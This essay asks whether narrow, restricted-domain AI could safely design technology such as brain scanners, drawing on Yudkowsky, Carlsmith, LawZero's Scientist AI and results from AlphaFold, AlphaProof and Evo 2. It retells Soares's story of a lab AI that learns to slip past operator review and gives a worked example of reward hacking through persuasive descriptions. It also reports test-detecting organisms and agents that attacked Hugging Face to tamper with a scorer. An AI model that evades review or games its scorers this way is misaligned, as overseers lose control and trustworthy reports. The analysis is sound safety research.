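Yudkowsky's argument is strong when the plan has to work in the open world, as it does for destroying GPUs, but weaker when the task is to produce a design. An AI that searches for the best shape of lens is a consequentialist in his sense, because it chooses shapes by what they would do to light. But if its model contains only glass and light, it can't find a shape that works by deceiving an operator. For the same reason, AlphaGo searches very hard but has never been a threat to anyone. Yudkowsky described an intermediate case, an AI that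 reasons about causes "across only this one preprogrammed domain" and hasn't learned to do so in a general way.

He asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems and not at manipulating people, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He could imagine an AI that built nanotechnology as narrowly as a beaver builds dams. He called this one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance, though he didn't expect it to happen. He thought designing nanomachines was a different kind of problem from predicting how proteins fold. If it were the same kind, people could use the next version of AlphaFold, which would be as safe as the last.

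Yudkowsky was predicting what training is likely to produce first, not claiming that hard technical work requires strategic awareness. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI "will need" a very general ability to search, Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that very little is necessary across all possible designs. Developers can affect what training produces through the data and scoring they use, which leaves more room for a restricted-domain AI than his tone suggests.

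### Why planning might appear anyway

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect that developers will end up with systems that plan and are strategically aware, and he puts most weight on how useful such systems are. Planning is a powerful way to get results in a complicated environment that doesn't allow much trial and error, and strategic awareness helps a system understand what is going on and deal with other agents. Planning can help even with pure prediction, since a system has to decide which data to look at and which line of reasoning to follow. He says he would be substantially comforted if other kinds of system could do the same work.

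The techniques available to developers might also favour general agents with a broad picture of the world, even for tasks that don't require them. Carlsmith compares this to a world in which the only cheap wood is flammable, so there is an incentive to make flammable tables even though nobody wants a table that burns. Many useful tasks, such as designing a railway system, offer little data to learn from, so the cheapest approach may be to train a general agent and then adapt it. He notes that training on internet text is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation.

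His remaining reason is that planning and awareness could be by-products. A system trained only to predict text might learn to plan internally, and its developers might not be able to tell. A system might also infer something strategically important from innocent-looking data, or several simple systems might behave like an agent when they interact.

These reasons don't all apply equally to a brain scanner. Designing one requires planning about optics and tissue, but Carlsmith's uses for strategic awareness are mostly in business, war and politics, which the scanner's makers can handle themselves. They also have less reason to accept a dangerous property to save money, as the buyer of the flammable table does. A company that sells AI to everyone has to compete on price, but a group that needs a single machine for a decisive task can pay for unusual training, provided it isn't in a close race.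 The by-product argument is the most worrying for them, because it applies even when nobody wants the result.

Carlsmith also warns against being too sure that a task needs a particular ability. He says arguments of the form "humans do X using Y, so an AI that does X will need Y" have a "quite poor" track record. When he wrote in 2021, it was unclear whether the AI systems that wrote complex code or played StarCraft, a strategy game, planned at all, though someone might have expected those tasks to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars manage with little understanding of the big picture. Burying nuts for the winter looks like foresight, but squirrels may do it without planning ahead.

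This is evidence against the claim that nanotechnology or brain scanning obviously requires a model of the wider world. It doesn't prove that either can be done without one, because the examples concern particular levels of skill. Carlsmith adds that it's a separate question which methods a system will use when training pushes it to its limit.

Dividing the work among several systems also leaves open whether it requires planning about the wider world. In Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, one system proposes plans, another predicts what each plan would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue the company's earnings, though none does so alone. A scanner project could use the same arrangement, with one system proposing designs, another predicting their resolution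 and a third predicting their effect on tissue. The combination would plan, but only about scanners. It would gain strategic awareness only if one of the systems, or all of them together, modeled the effects of gaining power.

Narrowness offers much less protection once a system has strategic awareness. Carlsmith agrees that a planner skilled at one kind of science, but not at hacking or persuasion, seems much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. But he points out that a system skilled only in science can design a new virus, and one skilled only at hacking can copy itself widely. Similarly, a system that designs scanners and understands its situation would know enough about nerve cells to hurt people.

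### A laboratory assistant that drifts into strategy

Soares later wrote the most detailed story of how a technical system could start to outmanoeuvre its operators, a problem he calls deep deceptiveness. In the story, an AI is helping to design something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, as a step towards surgery that would enhance human brains, and it sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its makers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that some internal mechanism shuts down any thought that looks like the beginning of a deceptive one.

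The AI has recently done well by simplifying its plans and checking the simple version for flaws. When it does this with a long set of instructions, it notices that longer instructions lead to longer delays. From this pattern, it estimates a more than 1% chance that this set will block the laboratory for 200 years. The operators read long instructions before acting on them and often throw them away. The AI doesn't know this because its makers kept such rejections out of its memory so that it wouldn't learn to resist them.

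The AI looks for the cause of the delays and finds that they depend on how long and unfamiliar the instructions are, and on the style of the operators' questions that day. Its thoughts then start breaking off because they are getting close to the subject of operator review. The part of the AI that monitors its progress detects only that some useful work has stalled. It tries another method that has worked before, translating the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted lines and solving it there. Some of the points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one checks. The block on deception has never applied to such networks, which the AI also uses for strategy games, so the search continues without interruption. The search finds that the AI should wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen small requests first.

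No single step was deceptive, and each was a habit of thought that the AI needs for its work. Soares argues that the AI can in fact benefit from deceiving its operators, and that a system good at finding useful facts will tend to find this one by some route. Developers could train the AI not to look at problems from new angles, but that would cripple it. He sees two alternatives. Developers could make it true that deceiving the operators wouldn't help the AI, or they could understand its thinking well enough to ensure that it never combines such steps into deception. He thinks the second takes far more mastery than people expect. He calls his story unlikely and too specific, and expects a real case to be stranger.

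The story is a plausible account of a general AI that is blocked from thinking certain thoughts, which is roughly Yudkowsky's epistemic exclusion. A restricted-domain AI instead lacks the relevant knowledge, so it wouldn't know that operators exist, but much of the story would still apply to it. From only a record of its instructions and the delays, it could learn that a dozen small requests on a Tuesday make the next long one go through faster, and so avoid human review without knowing that there was any.

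The developers could remove the evidence by replacing rejected experiments with others and having the laboratory return every batch of results after the same fixed delay. The AI could then learn nothing from the delays. Drexler's practice of restarting from a saved checkpoint would also stop the AI from collecting such patterns across tasks. It would be safer still to train the AI without a laboratory and score its designs another way.

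### Scoring by simulator and scoring by results

Suppose developers train an AI to design parts for a brain scanner, and a physics simulator scores each design. The AI submits the dimensions and materials of a lens, the simulator calculates how sharp the image would be, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The operators have no part in this process, so nothing the AI can submit would raise its score by affecting them.

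Now suppose that the AI also writes a description of each design, a laboratory builds and tests it, and a technician records whether it worked. The AI earns a reward of 1 for each recorded success. Design A works 60% of the time and its description is plain, so the technician records a success 60% of the time. Design B works only 40% of the time, but its description is so persuasive that the technician records a success 75% of the time. If the AI submits B with probability p, and A otherwise, then

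average recorded success = 0.60(1 − p) + 0.75p = 0.60 + 0.15p

average real success = 0.60(1 − p) + 0.40p = 0.60 − 0.20p

The recorded rate rises with p, so training pushes the AI towards submitting B every time. When it does, the real success rate has fallen from 60% to 40%. Out of 1,000 tests of B, the technician records 750 successes, and at least 350 of them are false.

This is a case of what Carlsmith calls a proxy problem. The developers want designs that work, but they reward recorded success, and strong training finds ways to get success recorded without a working design. In one of his examples, people rated a robot hand on how well it grasped objects, and it learned to move so that it only appeared to grasp them. It learned this without any knowledge of people. Similarly, the scanner AI might find persuasive descriptions by trial and error, without any strategic awareness. But once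 training rewarded these descriptions, it would also favour any knowledge about technicians that made them more persuasive.

In the conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested comparing how much extra reward a nanoengineer would gain by starting to model people with how much it would gain by getting better at nanoengineering. In the laboratory, switching from A to B gains 15 percentage points. The AI would have to raise A's success rate from 60% to 75% to gain as much by engineering alone. In the simulator, the AI gains nothing by modeling people.

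Yudkowsky didn't think this measure settled much. Our ancestors gained an evolutionary advantage from making handaxes and scheming against each other, and the same genes later turned out to be good for building nuclear power stations. An AI could likewise gain an ability that its training never rewarded. This objection is fair, but his own account of human evolution suggests a limit to it. He thought our ancestors learned to model other people by competing with them and then applied this skill to themselves, and that this self-reflection did a lot to make their intelligence general. An AI that trains on lenses has no rivals to outwit, so its training would lack that step.

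General-purpose models sometimes plan around the people and programs that score them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left those tasks and attacked the company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident with two colleagues from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common stated reason was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The incident is weak evidence about narrow systems, because these agents already knew what tests, scorers and companies are and had the skills to act on that knowledge.

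A simulator doesn't remove every problem, because training will exploit its mistakes. For example, an AI might design an impossibly thin lens that gets a perfect score because the simulator ignores bending. Selection can also produce something that looks like deception in a system with no model of people. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria, around 2000, tried to limit how fast some simulated organisms reproduced. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that reproduced faster than their parents. Eventually the organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. A scanner AI might similarly produce designs that do well only under test conditions. That would waste time and could be dangerous if nobody noticed, but it's a much smaller danger than an AI that understands its testers.

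A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a simulator of brain tissue good enough to replace real experiments. The developers could use laboratory measurements to improve the simulator without directly rewarding the AI for them. People would still choose which designs to build and which version of the AI to keep, but those choices would exert only the weak selection pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

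### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes almost the opposite remedy, an AI that would learn about everything, including people, but have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this design Scientist AI, and Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is trying to build it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness. They want to increase intelligence and limit the other two. A restricted-domain AI also has few actions open to it, but its makers mainly limit what it knows.

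LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces unwanted goals to the way developers train today's models. People write to persuade, entertain or get something done, so a model that imitates human text also learns how people pursue goals. Developers then train it to please its users. The paper argues that this teaches the model to "care" about the consequences of its outputs and leads to flattery and unintended goals.

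Fornasiere and colleagues would begin by rewriting the training data so that it separates facts from claims. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to repeat them. A Scientist AI would learn the fact that many people had written them, and would have to infer the Earth's shape from all the evidence. The data would likewise present a person's wish for power as a fact about that person.

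They also require "consequence invariance", meaning that training never uses information about what happened in the world as a result of a prediction. The simulator-scored designer meets a similar condition, but the technician's record breaks it. The system's two main components are a generator and an estimator. The generator suggests hypotheses and arguments and doesn't have to be trustworthy. The estimator gives probabilities and has to be neutral because it judges the generator's output.

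Predictions can affect what they predict, which makes neutrality harder to define. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the estimator announces 10%, but announcing 90% would frighten depositors and raise the chance to 90%. Both answers would be accurate, so rewarding accuracy doesn't favor either one, and an estimator that preferred one outcome could cause it while still answering accurately. LawZero's solution is to ask only what the probability would be *if* the estimator gave a certain answer, and to choose between the answers that would be accurate by a rule that ignores their consequences. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such conditional questions is an open problem.

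LawZero published a formal safety argument in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, train a Predictor to approximate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. A guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how likely harm is if the system gives an answer and if it withholds one, and compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

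excess risk = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the probability of harm if the system answers, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. If answering raises the probability from 1% to 2%, the excess is about 0.70, meaning the odds have roughly doubled. The system withholds the answer when the excess is above a set limit.

A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way, or the guardrail would catch it. Bengio and colleagues argue that such Predictors are extremely rare among all possible ones, and that training does not favor them because it never rewards the consequences of an answer. As a rough illustration, if a disaster needs thirty particular wrong answers, each with a one in ten chance of occurring, the chance of all thirty is 10⁻³⁰ when the errors are independent. If the errors share a cause, such as a hidden goal, the chance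 could be as high as one in ten. The argument therefore depends heavily on training not producing a hidden goal, which consequence invariance is meant to ensure.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they list requirements for rewriting the data but don't supply a finished method. They also acknowledge that their result depends on assumptions about training and doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data. They argue well that a system trained to predict need not develop goals of its own, but their argument isn't yet evidence that anyone can train such a system.

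### Whether using a predictor makes it an agent

Turning an accurate predictor into an agent takes very little code. A program could generate a thousand messages to a company, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to make the company sign a contract, send the most promising one, and repeat the process for the next step. Although the predictor would have no goal, the combined system would pursue the contract using all of the predictor's information about people. By Carlsmith's definitions, it would be an agentic planner with strategic awareness. This is also what Yudkowsky meant when he said that the hypothetical planner was one command away from acting.

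*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal doesn't think through the consequences of success and will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Yudkowsky raised a related worry in 2021 about pivotal acts that consist only of predicting text. If the text is about deep reasoning in pursuit of goals, a system must be able to do such reasoning to predict it, so calling the system a predictor doesn't help.

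LawZero acknowledges that its system could be part of an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a model of human text "can easily be given goal-directedness" by the software around it, and Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't rule out such use. They respond that the agency would then be in ordinary code that people can read and audit, and that the Predictor would check each action for harm. For public access, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only factual questions, not questions about how agents would behave, since someone could otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug.

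A predictor that answers a question and stops is safer than an agent, and a goal written into a program is easier to find than one hidden in a neural network. But that safety depends on who controls the system and what they add to it. Even if a careful group keeps to the rules, a thief or a careless employee could turn the predictor into an agent in an afternoon by running it in a loop.

Designing a brain scanner would be a particularly hard case for this arrangement. A Scientist AI has no drive to run experiments, so if two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them instead of looking for a test to decide between them. People, or software with a goal, would have to plan the experiments. Most of the hard search for a design would happen in the generator, which LawZero doesn't hold to the same safety standard, so safety would depend heavily on whether the estimator recognised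 a harmful design.

Restricted knowledge has a clear advantage here. If someone runs an AI that knows only lenses and nerve cells in a loop, it becomes an automatic designer of scanners but still can't plan around people. However, it also can't warn its makers how a scanner might harm society, whereas a Scientist AI might be able to. Developers could combine the two approaches by training a narrow AI and never rewarding it for what its designs cause in the world. If one safeguard failed, the other might still hold. An AI that picked up some forbidden knowledge would not have been trained to use it, and an AI that developed a goal would know little about the people in its way.

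## What narrow systems have achieved beside general-purpose models

Developers have built narrow systems for proteins, proofs and DNA, and some of them are very good, though nobody has trained an AI to design brain scanners. Their results make it possible to check Yudkowsky's claim on Arbital, made some years before AlphaFold, that skill at proteins and engineering alone could be pivotal. Narrow systems have now taken the first two of the three steps he named, which were predicting the structure of proteins and inverting that model to design new ones. The third is solving engineering problems well enough to reach molecular nanotechnology (machines built with control over individual atoms).

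### Predicting and designing proteins

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to do it from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and made public. Given a new protein, it first looks up related proteins from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network repeatedly refines its estimate of which positions lie close together and then places the atoms in space.

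In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered a competition to predict protein structures. The organisers kept the measured structures secret until the teams had submitted their predictions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

Protein design quickly followed structure prediction. David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RFdiffusion (2023) from a network that predicted structures. They scrambled the positions of amino acids in known proteins and trained the network to restore them. Starting from noise, the trained network produces the backbone of a new protein. A second network chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone, and the group uses AlphaFold to check the choice. When the group designed proteins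 to attach to chosen targets, about 19% of the designs worked in the laboratory. Earlier methods often required testing thousands of candidates.

BindCraft (2025) uses AlphaFold almost in reverse. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts a new protein's amino acids until AlphaFold predicts that the protein will attach to the target. Its makers report that between 10% and 100% of their designs worked, depending on the target. Yudkowsky had guessed that designers could favour "strong predictable folds" and so avoid the harder job of predicting how natural proteins fold. He was right, since these methods discard any design whose shape AlphaFold can't predict with confidence.

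None of these systems has anything like strategic awareness. AlphaFold only makes predictions. BindCraft searches for a design that will have a certain effect, so it is a small consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense, but it can represent only the effects of amino acids on one another. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that designing nanomachines was a different kind of problem from predicting how proteins fold. Designing proteins turned out to be much the same kind of problem as predicting how they fold, which is encouraging for restricted-domain AI, although designing nanomachines may still be different.

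### The step nobody has taken

Nobody has built the kind of molecular nanotechnology Yudkowsky had in mind. He singles it out because machines that small operate very fast and because the world holds an "infinite stock of perfectly machined spare parts (aka atoms)". Designed proteins are a plausible start, since living cells already use proteins as machinery. But a useful machine has to pick up a part, move it, attach it and let go, in that order, and AlphaFold mostly predicts static structures.

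The first obstacle is data. AlphaFold learned from 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, but no similar archive exists for working nanomachines.

Simulation could in principle fill the gap, but it has to be extremely accurate. How often a molecule takes one shape and not another depends exponentially on the difference in energy between them:

ratio = exp(energy difference / 0.593)

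Here the energy is in kilocalories per mole, and 0.593 is the value for room temperature. An error of 1 kcal/mol makes the ratio wrong by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 kcal/mol makes it wrong by a factor of about 157. Microsoft's BioEmu (2025), a network that predicts how a protein shifts between shapes, has a typical error of around 1 kcal/mol. This is impressive for a single protein, but predictions for a machine with many moving parts would contain many such errors.

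More exact calculations take a lot of computing. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules, a collection of more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations that took about six billion processor hours. The largest molecules in it have 350 atoms, while even a small protein has over a thousand. Simulating a machine for long enough is also difficult. An ordinary simulation advances about two millionths of a billionth of a second per step, so simulating one thousandth of a second takes 500 billion steps.

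That leaves laboratory work, which is slow but reliable. Suppose a machine has twenty parts and each design has a 50% chance of working. An AI that had to get all twenty right at once would succeed about one time in a million. If people test the parts separately, they need two attempts per part on average, or forty in all. This favours Christiano's view that large projects can be assembled from small tasks with quick feedback, although parts that work alone may still fail together.

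In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, thinks the remaining obstacles to surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence. Wang has a commercial interest in saying this because he sells AI. But he is probably right that experimentation is an obstacle in nanotechnology, and it would slow down a general-purpose model as well as a narrow one.

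Yudkowsky also suggests that ordinary factories that could build copies of themselves, without nanotechnology, might be pivotal given enough time. But an AI running them would have to know about mining, shipping, electricity and probably customs, so this route is a poor fit for a restricted-domain AI.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate some 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It spent most of its training trying to prove or disprove formal statements. A version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, produced some 80 million of these by translating about a million problems from ordinary language, often in many versions. Training reinforced the choices that led to proofs Lean accepted.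 For a very hard problem, AlphaProof could generate easier variants, train on those, and then return to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. The comparison with students is a little generous to the systems, because people translated the problems into Lean by hand and the systems took up to three days on some of them. DeepMind's paper on the method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to the timeline kept by Lean FRO, which develops the language.

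AlphaProof plans as AlphaGo does, by looking many steps ahead, but each step is part of a proof, and nothing in its task corresponds to gaining or losing power. Although it outputs only proofs, the first stage of its training used code and mathematical texts, which include programmers' comments and mentions of people. DeepMind was trying to win medals and did not try to keep the network ignorant of the outside world. A developer who wanted a prover without that knowledge would have to drop the first stage of training, or clean its text thoroughly, and find a source of problems other than Gemini.

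### Evo 2

Evo 2 comes closer to training on a single domain. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released it in 2025 with up to 40 billion parameters, far more than most of the filtered language models have. It learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on about nine trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and it can take in up to a million letters at once.

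To make misuse harder, its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data. They report that the model did poorly on tasks involving those viruses as a result.

Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is harmful without having been trained on medical records. It compares the probabilities of the normal and mutated sequences, and an improbable change is more likely to damage something that evolution has preserved. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity sorted harmful from harmless mutations in a well-studied cancer gene with over 90% accuracy. Its developers also found patterns inside the network that correspond to gene boundaries and features of protein structure, which no one had labelled. The model can generate sequences as long as a small genome, but a sequence that looks natural in computer analysis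 may not work in a cell.

Evo 2's training data included human DNA, so the model has learned a good deal about the human body but, as far as anyone can tell, nothing about what people believe or want. An AI that designs brain scanners would likewise need to know about the body without knowing about people's beliefs and desires. Evo 2 also predicts without planning, and DNA contains no description of a computer. The genomes of dogs and wheat bear the marks of thousands of years of breeding, and a much more capable model might infer from them that something had bred these species. There is no sign that Evo 2 has come close to this.

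### General-purpose models overtake in mathematics

AlphaProof's advantage lasted about a year. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had scored 35 out of 42 at that year's Olympiad, enough for gold. In *openai claiming gold medal results*, a discussion among Lean users, Jiang, Nash and colleagues (2025) quoted the claim that three former medallists had graded the work independently, and noted that the model had produced no solution to the sixth problem. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an investor's podcast, OpenAI's team attributes the result to general techniques for longer reasoning. In a year, the time models could spend thinking had grown from a tenth of a minute to about a hundred minutes.

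In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with slightly fewer problems. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

Models were also beginning to solve problems that, unlike these, had no known answers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results on long-standing open questions. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) relayed OpenAI's claim that each cost less than $2,000, and remarked that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution. Some results may have cost far more. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians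 in shock* (2026) repeats an allegation by two mathematicians that OpenAI used their ideas and about $15 million of computing power on its Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI denies the allegations.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, claiming progress on 372 problems. This time it disclosed the number of attempts. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. It claimed progress on about 9% of the problems, a remarkable rate if the results are correct.

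OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the construction that the two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a proof checked in Lean. About 42% of the main results have such proofs, according to OpenAI's repository, cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be right or repairable, but with some serious errors.

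Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. One of the experts called the proof's implications "staggering".

### The Riemann hypothesis

The full hypothesis was proved a few weeks later. In August 2026, Howlett had reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on a related question but couldn't prove the hypothesis itself. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, 17 million lines long and written in Lean, that he had found with an internal version of Claude.

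The proof passed its checks within a day, though early reports treated it as an unverified claim. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified that the proof is correct. They used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the actual hypothesis rather than a similar statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the argument, including two with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument. The checkers worked on an inert copy so that any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

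Claude's share of the work is known from Alpöge's own account, given in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and near the end it "far outpaced me", he wrote. He isn't yet an expert on the parts that Claude supplied. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that by December no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

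This is very close to how Yudkowsky's proof oracle would work. People accept an argument that nobody fully understands, from a system they don't need to trust, because a simple program has checked it. Unlike the oracle, Claude was also trained on text about people, computers and off switches.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives two readings of the event. One follows Yudkowsky, who called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The other is that the ability may not extend much beyond mathematics and coding, and models that can prove the hardest theorems may still struggle to plan a wedding. The second reading would be good news for restricted-domain AI, since it implies that technical ability can be separate from worldly competence. But Claude learned about both technical and worldly subjects,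 so its success can't settle whether a system could have the technical ability alone.

An example from biology is much less clear. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* later reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude contributed to a human project that was already well advanced and relied on years of other people's laboratory work.

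### Why breadth helps

General-purpose models also benefit in mathematics from training on a broad literature. Early reviewers of the Riemann proof told reporters that it combines results from many parts of number theory, and that a central idea is to apply methods from a different setting. A system trained only on isolated exercises would have had to rediscover those results and methods. Breadth also helps where data are scarce. If a laboratory has run only two hundred experiments on a new kind of lens, a model trained on those alone learns very little, while one also trained on the optics literature can start with good guesses. Skills can transfer too, as OpenAI's Olympiad team found with long reasoning.

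However, most of this breadth is within science. Number theory doesn't require knowing how to manipulate people, and a restricted-domain AI could read every theorem ever published if its developers first removed the names, prefaces and comments. It would mainly lose people's ordinary explanations of how they think. That could be a serious loss, since Shah points out that an AI learns reasoning most easily from people.

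The companies have also spent far more on general-purpose models than on mathematics-only systems like AlphaProof, because general-purpose models have more potential customers. The record therefore doesn't show how much those models have gained from breadth and how much from bigger budgets.

Narrow systems still outperform general-purpose models where data are plentiful, non-textual, and come with a clear measure of success. For example, the best way for a general-purpose model to predict a protein's structure is to run AlphaFold. But any general-purpose model that can operate a narrow system gains its abilities, so the competition favors general-purpose models more than it appears to. A project restricted to narrow systems would have human scientists operate the same tools, and they work more slowly.

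### The price of restriction

Hubinger wondered in 2020 whether machine learning would handle technical problems as well as it handles language. It has done so for proteins, and a project restricted to narrow systems would currently give up little or nothing on protein prediction and design. In mathematics, the gap between narrow systems and general-purpose models is large. The Riemann proof came 28 months after AlphaProof's silver medal, so a project that had stayed with the 2024 system would be at least that far behind. A project that had kept improving its prover would be less far behind, but nobody can say by how much.

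A simple calculation converts a loss of efficiency into a delay. Suppose that restricted training needs k times as much computing power to reach a given ability, and that better chips, bigger budgets and better methods together multiply the effective computing power of leading projects by g each year. Then

delay in years = log k / log g

With g = 10, which is only a round number for illustration, the delays are as follows.

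| Extra computing power needed (k) | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1.06 | About 9 days |
| 1.8 | 3 months |
| 10 | 1 year |
| 100 | 2 years |

The first row is roughly the loss Shilov and colleagues measured after removing biology from a small language model. Within Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years, a project that began level with its rivals could tolerate a k between 1.8 and 100, or less if it needed time to use the result. It could clearly tolerate leaving out one subject, but leaving out nearly all human writing might raise k far above 100 or make some abilities unreachable. No experiment has measured the effect of leaving out that much.

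Laboratory work adds a delay that computing power can't remove. Suppose developing a brain scanner with a narrow AI takes twenty rounds of experiments at four weeks each, or eighty weeks in total. A general-purpose model that planned its experiments better might need only twelve rounds, or forty-eight weeks. The narrow-AI project would finish thirty-two weeks later, but both would miss a three-month deadline.

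A restricted project has to start early, and narrow systems have often been ahead of general-purpose models. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures accurately two years before ChatGPT was released, and AlphaProof helped achieve a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad a year before a general-purpose model did. Narrow systems have since lost that lead in mathematics, but a narrow project could still have one in molecular engineering if its developers can get enough data and laboratory time before general-purpose models learn to run the same tools and experiments by themselves.

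## From a narrow system's output to a completed act

If a narrow project designed a brain scanner before its rivals, it would at first have only a computer file. People would still have to check the design, build the machine and use it. Before the AI could start, someone would also have had to turn the project's aim into a problem it could solve. All these steps require knowledge that a restricted-domain AI lacks, so people or other systems have to supply it.

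### Posing the problem

An engineer could turn part of the goal "let fifty researchers think 10,000 times faster" into an optics problem. For example, the problem could be to image 1.4 litres of soft tissue in under forty hours, showing details 10 nanometres across.

Drexler would have separate programs do this translation. A "chat-and-sketch-bot" discusses the requirements with the user and produces diagrams and tables. A second program turns these into a formal description of the task in physical terms. A third explains the results to the user and reports any requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to satisfy. The engineering programs receive the physical description but not the conversation. They propose designs, test them in simulation and store the best ones.

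The bot is the weak point of this arrangement. It has to model the user's language and preferences, and it is the part that interacts with people. If the developers used a general-purpose model for it, their least restricted system would define the problems that all the others solve. They could write the specifications themselves, which seems feasible because a project needs far fewer specifications than candidate designs.

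A specification also reveals information, whoever writes it. A capable learner could infer the size of an organ from the figure of 1.4 litres, that somebody is in a hurry from the forty-hour limit, and what an industry is like from a list of available materials. A number that could have taken any of 1,000 values carries up to 10 bits, so fifty such numbers carry up to 500. Twenty bits are enough to raise a hypothesis with million-to-one odds against it to about even odds. If 4% of those 500 bits concerned the people who wrote the specification, a very capable learner could raise such a hypothesis about them to even odds from a single task.

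Engineers can reveal less to the AI by dividing the problem, so that one system designs a lens and another a dye. They can also request more designs than they need. If they request scanner designs for every volume from a tenth of a litre to ten litres and use only one, the request reveals little about which organ they care about. This uses more computing power, but the engineers don't have to judge what the AI might infer from the volume they actually need.

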